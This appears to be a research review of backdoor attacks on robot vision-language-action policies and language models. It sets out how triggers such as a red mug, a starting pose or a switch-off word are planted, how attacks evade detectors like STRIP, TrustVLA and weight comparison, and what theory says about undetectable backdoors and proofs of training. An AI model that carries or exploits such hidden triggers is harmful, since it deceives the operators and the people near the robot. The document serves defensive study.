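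STRIP assumes that a strong trigger still determines the output when other images are overlaid on the scene. It raises an alarm if predictions for triggered frames vary less than half as much as those for clean frames. STRIP can miss an attack if the overlaid images also disrupt the trigger.

The study's main stealth result comes from the Isolation Forest, which the researchers set to flag about 10% of clean inputs. It flagged 96–98% of triggered inputs for the earlier State Backdoor attack but only 1–18% for the new attacks, so it could barely distinguish the new attacks from normal behaviour, if at all.

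Action distribution shift still detected the new attacks on the SO-100 data because it compares sets of movements. It can therefore detect that a robot makes one kind of movement far too often, even if each movement looks normal on its own.

None of these results shows that a downloader could find the backdoor, because every test used inputs that contained the trigger. An operator could run STRIP, the Isolation Forest or a version of the distribution test on live inputs, but there would be nothing to detect until the trigger appeared. The repetition test also requires knowing which movement the attacker wanted. It raises an alarm if that movement appears in more than 30% of second attempts, so it mainly measures whether the attack works reliably.

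According to the paper's introduction, the attacks on OpenVLA evaded all three defences, meaning every detector in the table except the Isolation Forest. This is exaggerated, because the results show it only on the suite of long tasks and only for the two attacks with a switch-off word. Those attacks fell below the repetition test's threshold because they succeeded in only 28% and 24% of cases there. The paper is also inconsistent about action distribution shift, which it describes in one place as missing the attacks on LIBERO and in another as detecting them on most suites.

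The Isolation Forest results on OpenVLA may not describe an active backdoor. The paper reports almost no difference between normal and triggered movements for the self-suppressing attack, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 28–50%. It interprets the similarity as evidence that the policy behaves normally when the backdoor is switched off, so the researchers may have taken the measurement in that state. OpenVLA also doesn't take joint positions as input, so they had to write the joint-position part of the trigger into the instruction as text.

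The comparison with older attacks has problems too. Syeda and Elmahallawy poisoned only 2% of the data for TabVLA (the earlier name of DropVLA) and SilentDrift, and wrote that the policies learned neither backdoor. But their table gives TabVLA success rates of 38% and 73%. The 73% is weak evidence that the trigger worked, because the same policy produced the attacker's movement on 44% of clean frames. In the repetition test, its success rate was zero. A low detection rate for TabVLA is therefore little evidence that the attack is hard to detect.

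### Painting over the trigger

Other defences try to remove the trigger from the camera image before the policy acts on it. TrustVLA, from Fu and colleagues, uses the policy's internal values to estimate how uncertain the policy is about each part of the image. In the poisoned policies they examined, a trigger made this uncertainty unusually uniform across the scene.

TrustVLA works as follows:

1. Record normal runs and use them to set an alarm threshold.
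2. Calculate a score for each new camera image, and pass the image to the policy unchanged if the score is normal.
3. If the score is too high, cover small regions that receive unusual attention in the model's later layers, and recalculate the score each time.
4. If covering a region brings the score back to normal, fill that region in to match its surroundings and give the policy the repaired image.
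5. If no small region works, report a fault so that the robot can stop.

With this defence, OpenVLA policies completed an average of 90.2% of triggered LIBERO trials with a BadVLA backdoor and 93.7% with an INFUSE backdoor, up from none. In the real-arm tests of BadVLA described earlier, the robot completed 15 of 30 strawberry tasks and 24 of 30 block tasks with the trigger present, compared with one of 30 on each without the defence. These results were close to its results without a trigger.

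TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean simulated runs for each attack, but its threshold came from clean runs in the same family of simulated tasks. A separate test with harmless grey and white patches also produced no false alarms, but it covered only 40 runs of one task. A laboratory whose lighting or objects change after calibration could get worse results.

In a test on saved internal measurements, calibrating TrustVLA on more samples also reduced false alarms, from 17.2% of clean samples with five calibration samples to 2.5% with 40. Fu and colleagues caution that these rates are not directly comparable with false-alarm rates over whole runs. Monitoring added about 6–21 milliseconds to each prediction on clean runs, while the policy itself took just over 100 milliseconds.

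*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar defence called Bera, which compares each part of the camera image with data from earlier successful runs. Bera masks parts that both look unusual and attract unusual attention, then reconstructs the image without them. The researchers tested it on two policies, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, with four real-robot tasks and 30 trials per result. Attack success fell from 90–97% to 3–13%, and clean success never fell by more than one trial in 30.

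Even when Bera stopped the attacker's movement, the robot did not always make the right one. With Bera running, DexGraspVLA completed its proper task in 67–83% of trials with the trigger. The main tests used a conspicuous trigger, a checkerboard covering 10% of the view. Bera was less effective against a red bottle cap, which fitted naturally into the scene. Li and colleagues report task success without the trigger but not how often Bera altered a harmless image, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The teams behind the two defences share three authors, and both defences would benefit from an independent test.

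Both methods work best if the trigger is a small, separate thing that the robot doesn't need for its task. *FlowHijack* (2026) describes triggers based on the state of an object in the scene or the arrangement of the background. If the trigger were a half-open drawer and the task were to close it, painting over the drawer would hide what the robot needed to see. Fu and colleagues exclude such triggers from their claims, along with filters over the whole image and triggers outside the camera image. The self-suppressing attack belongs to the last group because it doesn't change the image.

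An attacker could also train a policy to keep its internal values normal when the trigger appears. Fu and colleagues tried this in two small tests, and TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered runs in each. They don't claim that TrustVLA would resist every attacker who knows how it works.

Like the other run-time detectors, these defences can't show that a downloaded policy is safe before it runs, but they could help an owner investigate it. If TrustVLA keeps painting over the same mug, the owner can run the task with and without that mug and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

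### Scanners that search a language model for triggers

Developers of language models have scanners that look for a backdoor before anyone knows its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Microsoft that uses the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the training examples that implanted the backdoor.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has it generate 510 different continuations. It then tests recurring text fragments as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and different from its usual answers, and the model's attention to the trigger is low while it processes the rest of the prompt.

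The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner often does not need the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed trigger phrases and left context-dependent triggers for later work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of detecting such triggers, using a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the poisoned model related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This experiment tested only the scanner's basic assumption, not the whole scanner.

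Another method examines the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranked every token in the model's vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. Attackers can defeat the method by designing their training to evade it, although some trace may remain. In eight models trained this way, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in at least one part of the weights.

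None of these experiments tested a robot policy. A text scanner might find a trigger phrase in a VLA's instructions, particularly if the backdoor is in the language part. But a trigger such as a red mug or a starting pose isn't in the model's vocabulary, and the poisoned examples contain images and movements that the model can't simply write out as text. A scanner for robots would also need to recognise harmful movements. The Microsoft scanner tested separately for repeated phrases and insecure code, and neither test has an obvious equivalent for a robot arm.

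### Comparing the weights with a trusted base

A downloader with a trusted copy of the base checkpoint can compare it with a fine-tuned release. A program matches the arrays (tensors) by name and shape, converts them to the same number format and subtracts one file's values from the other's. The comparison shows which arrays are identical, which exist in only one file and how much each of the others has changed.

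Comparing a release's weights with those of its named base model can test some of the publisher's claims. If most weights are nearly identical, the release almost certainly came from that base, since separate training runs would not normally produce such close values. If the publisher claims to have trained only the part that produces actions, the image-processing arrays should be unchanged, and any difference there would need an explanation.

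Comparing a downloaded policy with a clean base doesn't show what the changes do. Fine-tuning normally alters millions of numbers, and the largest changes may be unrelated to a backdoor. When Fu and colleagues reset the 20% of components that had moved furthest from a clean base, attack success for BadVLA stayed at 99.9%. The same reset weakened INFUSE, but unevenly.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) combined weight comparison with searches for triggers and checks of the model's internal values and outputs, in experiments covering 18 language model checkpoints. In one backdoored model, most weights were close to the reference, but one difference stood out. A separate check for unusual patterns in the weights flagged only one of the two altered arrays. Tanveer presents the method as a way to decide which models need closer investigation, and explicitly not to certify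 a model as clean.

Comparing a fine-tuned checkpoint with its base can't reveal a backdoor that is already in the base. Suppose someone publishes a base checkpoint with an INFUSE backdoor and an honest user fine-tunes it. INFUSE puts the backdoor in the parts that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes, so the comparison would show the same pattern as any honest fine-tuning, with large changes in the action parts and almost none where the backdoor is. An older or independently stored copy of the base helps only if it predates the backdoor.

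### Safety limits outside the policy

A laboratory can also limit what the robot does, whatever the policy's weights contain. A separate controller can cap the arm's speed, stop it when it meets too much resistance and keep it inside a permitted space. These limits apply to every command, so they work without anyone knowing the trigger. They can also limit the effects of wrong action statistics or a compromised policy server.

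Reducing an arm's maximum speed to a quarter reduces its maximum kinetic energy to a sixteenth, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. If the limit is 25 cm per second and the controller needs 0.2 seconds to begin braking, the arm travels at most 5 cm before braking begins.

The limits have to be set where neither the release nor the computer running the policy can change them. If a limit is only a LeRobot processing step saved with the release, a malicious publisher could leave it out or set it too high. Limits in the robot's motor controller are safer, provided the policy's computer can't rewrite them.

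Even well-chosen limits on speed, force and position leave many harmful actions possible. A robot can drop an object, as in DropVLA, or pick up the wrong one, as in GoBA, without breaking any of them. A laboratory can reduce these risks by keeping people out of the robot's reach and not letting it handle anything dangerous or fragile.

A policy that stays within its limits may still have a backdoor, so the absence of an emergency stop doesn't verify the download. The controller should still record every command it blocks, along with the camera image at that moment. If the policy repeatedly outputs a command for a forbidden movement when the same object is in view, the owner can test that object as a possible trigger.

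## Theoretical limits on proving a model clean

Detectors such as TrustVLA rely on traces that known backdoors leave, and a future attacker may avoid leaving them. Cryptographers have therefore asked whether someone could build a backdoor that no practical program can find, even with full access to the model. Other researchers have tried to make the search unnecessary by letting publishers prove how they trained a model.

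### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays another company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank orders a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers one that works well on ordinary applications, but it keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application to flip the model's decision.

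The researchers call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. An inefficient program might find the backdoor, but it could take too long to be practical.

The guarantee also depends on what the inspector can see. An inspector with query access can only submit inputs and read outputs. One with full access has every weight and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes, the training data. Someone who downloads a policy has all its weights, so the full-access result matters more to them. The query-access result matters to someone whose robot gets its movements from another company's server.

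For query access, Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to sign files. The company adds a signature checker to the model, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's output. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the company's key, so testers will almost certainly never trigger the backdoor by trying inputs. This method works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most of modern cryptography already assumes.

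This method does not hide the signature checker, so an inspector with the weights could find it but could not work out an input that activates it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a test of the method on image classifiers, where checking signatures added significant computation.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

The full-access result covers networks with a single hidden layer. An honest company would draw that layer's weights at random and never train them. A dishonest company draws them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. In the main version, adding the key to an input flips the sign of every value in the hidden layer, which flips the final answer. To anyone without the key, the weights look like ordinary random numbers.

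To prove that nobody can detect the pattern, the researchers suppose that an efficient program can. That program could then solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve these problems, and they base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on that belief. A second version, for a network that replaces negative values with zero, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few of many dimensions.

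The proof covers every efficient detector, including those not yet invented. Unless the proof's assumptions are false, no such detector can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model.

But the proof doesn't show that every robot policy could hide such a backdoor, because it requires weights that an honest company would leave random, which give the attacker a known distribution to imitate. Most of the weights in a VLA come from training, and nobody has an exact description of how they should be distributed. The trigger is also a precise change to the input numbers. Lighting and camera noise alter every pixel, so an attacker would probably need access to the camera feed to deliver it. The proof does not cover physical triggers, such as a red mug on the table, and Fu and colleagues' results show that a program can detect some of these.

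Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can convert a network into one that behaves identically but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of fine-tuning, but the network could not learn anything new, so a laboratory that tried to teach it a task would quickly notice. INFUSE is more worrying in practice because a policy backdoored this way can still learn.

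### Attempts to extend the result to larger networks

In 2026, three groups studied networks closer to those people use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a result for networks with many layers. The backdoor it describes lets its owner change an input a great deal while the output stays almost the same. A robot with such a backdoor could continue a movement even though the image now shows an obstacle.

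The guarantee holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. The inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), where n is the number of values entering the first layer and m is the number leaving it. If the layer compressed a million values to 100, the bound would be about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The network's first layer must consist of random weights that training never changes, its later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Camera pixels meet the last condition, but VLAs normally fail the first because training changes their first image layer. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the key to the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 gives its owner no real advantage, because people without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that are at least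 as strong.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that undetectable backdoors can be added to already trained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers, the type of network OpenVLA uses to process images. Their attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where zero means no better than guessing.

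The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model that has random noise added to its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that ordinary training does not produce such a copy. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector should not reject it. That is reasonable if an inspector must never reject a harmless model. But a cautious laboratory could refuse any release with unexplained noise in its weights, since few honest publishers would have a reason to add it, and the proof does not show that the laboratory would miss the noise.

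Eggen and colleagues built their own backdoor for two common types of image classifier, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable. They also assume the inspector has no clean version of the model, which is usually true after a download. None of the three groups tested a robot policy.

### Backdoors taught only through poisoned data

An attacker who can only contribute training data has much less room to hide a backdoor behind cryptography. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger rule through the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot teach it to the model.

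In the earlier example, five of 500 demonstrations teach a policy to reach for a blue cup. A defender with 500 similar examples, each labelled as triggering the backdoor or not, could train a model to recognise the trigger in new scenes. Kaneko's experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with the theory. The attacker and the defender both learned the secret rule as they got more examples if it was learnable, and neither did better than chance if it was too hard to learn.

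The proof does not depend on the type of network, so it should apply to robots if someone can tell from the movements whether the backdoor has activated. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and someone who has downloaded a suspicious policy usually has none. Kaneko states that the result concerns working out the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The result also does not apply when a checkpoint publisher writes a backdoor directly into the weights.

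### Defending against a backdoor without finding it in the weights

An operator may not need to know whether a policy has a backdoor if a program can recognise the trigger when it appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a clean model, receives a trigger drawn at random from the possible inputs, and makes a backdoored version that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the clean model on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

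One defence is to train several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and let them vote on the input in question. If ε is small enough, most samples will contain no altered answers, so the vote will usually match the clean model. If the suspect model's answer differs from the vote, that suggests the input contains a trigger.

With unlimited computing power, the best possible defence fails with a probability roughly proportional to ε × d, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. SmolVLA has about 450 million parameters. If its VC dimension were also 450 million, the guarantee would hold only for a backdoor that affected far fewer than one input in 450 million. Each new model trained for the defence would also need far more than 450 million examples, so the defence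 could take more resources than training a policy from scratch.

For simple types of model that an efficient program can learn from examples, Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence against backdoors exists. For general computer circuits, they prove that none exists, assuming that one-way functions exist and that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that two versions with the same behaviour look alike. Known methods for such scrambling are far too slow for practical use. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the backdoor's trigger is random, which favours the defender because a real attacker can choose the trigger, such as a red mug. They make this assumption because an attacker who picks the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

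Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* how to remove some backdoors without detecting them. Their method calculates the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to other inputs, rather than relying on the model's answer to that input.

Suppose the correct output is a straight-line function of one number, and a defender is suspicious of the input 5. The model outputs 5 for an input of 2 and 9 for an input of 4. The line through these two points gives 11 for an input of 5, regardless of what the model would output there. The defender repeats this with other randomly chosen pairs of inputs and takes the median, so a few corrupted outputs don't change the result.

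This works because the defender knows the general form of the correct answers. Versions exist for answers close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes/no inputs. No version can work for every task, because in some tasks the suspect model's answers are no more useful than ordinary training examples, so the defender might as well train a new model.

None of the known versions fits robot control, because the correct movement is not close to a linear function of the pixels and a blend of two camera images may not show a possible scene. Averaging the model's outputs over slightly noisy copies of an input is easier to apply, but it protects only against triggers smaller than the noise. A mug used as a trigger is much larger than that, which is consistent with the finding that random image noise barely weakened INFUSE.

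### Rerunning parts of a training log

If nobody can be sure of finding a backdoor in the weights, a publisher could show how it produced them. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes a scheme in which the publisher keeps a log that lets others repeat parts of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a related scheme in which the publisher records the settings, the training data and snapshots of the weights.

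A verifier loads one snapshot, trains on the data listed for the next stretch of training and compares the result with the following snapshot. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) measures the difference relative to how far the weights moved in that stretch. If the weights moved a distance of 10 and the rerun ends 0.2 away from the recorded snapshot, the error is 2%.

The match cannot be exact, because computers round numbers, and different hardware may add them in a different order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Training repeats such additions billions of times, so the verifier has to allow some error, and a dishonest publisher can try to hide changes within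 it.

The SmolVLA fine-tune *pick_red_30k* took 30,000 training steps. With a snapshot every 1,000 steps, its log would have 30 segments and take up about 28 GB. The same number of OpenVLA snapshots would take up about 465 GB. Both logs would need more space if they also stored the training program's internal values, which a close rerun requires.

Rerunning every segment takes as much computation as the original training, so verifiers rerun only a few. If one of the 30 segments is falsified, rerunning three at random gives them a 10% chance of checking it. If ten are falsified, the chance of checking at least one is 72%. Verifiers can also search the whole log for sudden changes in the weights or in the model's performance, which takes much less computation.

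Researchers soon found ways to forge these logs. The attacks in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) require the forger to be able to modify the training data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) gives examples of logs that pass verification despite containing weight changes that honest training could not produce. The 2023 *Tools* paper claims that its combined checks address every attack on proof-of-learning published by then, but they are not guaranteed to address later ones.

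Proof-of-learning is also meant to show who did the training, not whether the data was poisoned. It therefore treats a forgery as dishonest only if it takes less computing than the original training. A publisher who trained on poisoned demonstrations can provide a genuine log, and one who wants to leave them out of the log may be willing to use extra computing to forge it.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* comes closer to what a robot laboratory needs, because its verifier tries to establish that the training log describes the original run. But it counts a log as false only if the data or settings differ substantially from the real ones. The DropVLA attack needed only one or two poisoned episodes, so a threshold that tolerates small differences could miss such an attack.

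The paper also suggests that publishers commit to their data before training begins, which would make it harder to invent a convenient dataset afterwards. A laboratory could do this by publishing the hash of a RoboLineage dataset lock. Committing to the data would be harder for a robot that learns while it practises, because nobody knows the data in advance.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

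A training log reveals the publisher's data, which may include video from inside people's homes. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a verifier confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing its private inputs. The publisher commits to a dataset and a set of weights using hash-like values, then proves that a stated training program produced those weights from that dataset. The verifier can check the short proof without repeating any training, but producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself.

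*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) reports that early practical systems handled little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical model. A later system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. VGG-11 is the largest named network for which the paper cites a proof of training, though proofs for larger networks may exist. The standard version has about 133 million parameters, and versions for small images have far fewer, so SmolVLA is at least three times as large as VGG-11, and OpenVLA, with about 7 billion parameters, is at least 50 times as large.

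At 15 minutes per step, proving 30,000 steps would take about ten months even for VGG-11. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, it would take roughly three years for SmolVLA and 45 years for OpenVLA. Using many computers at once would shorten the wait. The SmolVLA and OpenVLA estimates are crude, and they are too low if Kaizen's test used one of the smaller versions of VGG-11.

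Liang and colleagues report a much faster result, 131 seconds for the main operations they measured on a language model with 13 billion parameters. The publisher commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test inputs, and the publisher proves how well the model performs on them. Despite the system's name, this does not prove how the model was trained. The proof could help a customer whose supplier keeps its weights secret, but someone who has downloaded a policy can run the same tests directly. In both cases, a backdoor stays hidden unless the test inputs contain the trigger.

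### What a perfect proof would leave out

Even if proofs of training took little compute and were impossible to forge, a publisher could still plant a backdoor through the random numbers used in training. In the full-access attack of Goldwasser and colleagues, the company runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with those numbers. To prevent this, the customer would have to supply the numbers, require proof that they were properly random, or have several independent parties generate them together.

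A proof of fine-tuning also doesn't cover how the starting weights were produced. A laboratory can honestly fine-tune a base checkpoint that contains an INFUSE backdoor and correctly prove every step. The proof rules out other changes during fine-tuning, but the base checkpoint's training would need its own proof.

Poisoned data passes verification for the same reason. Suppose a publisher commits to the same 500 demonstrations, including the five with the blue cup, and proves that a public training program, fair random numbers and a clean base checkpoint produced the released weights from this dataset. The robot still picks up the cup, although everything in the proof is true.

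The proof would still help an investigation if the publisher released the demonstrations, because reviewers would know they had the complete training set. If the publisher uses a zero-knowledge proof to keep the demonstrations private, nobody else can look for the five bad ones. In principle, the publisher could prove that every hidden demonstration had passed a particular check, such as whether the recorded actions match the arm's movements. That might exclude the altered recordings used in SilentDrift and DropVLA. GoBA's demonstrations would pass, because people actually steered the arm to the wrong object.
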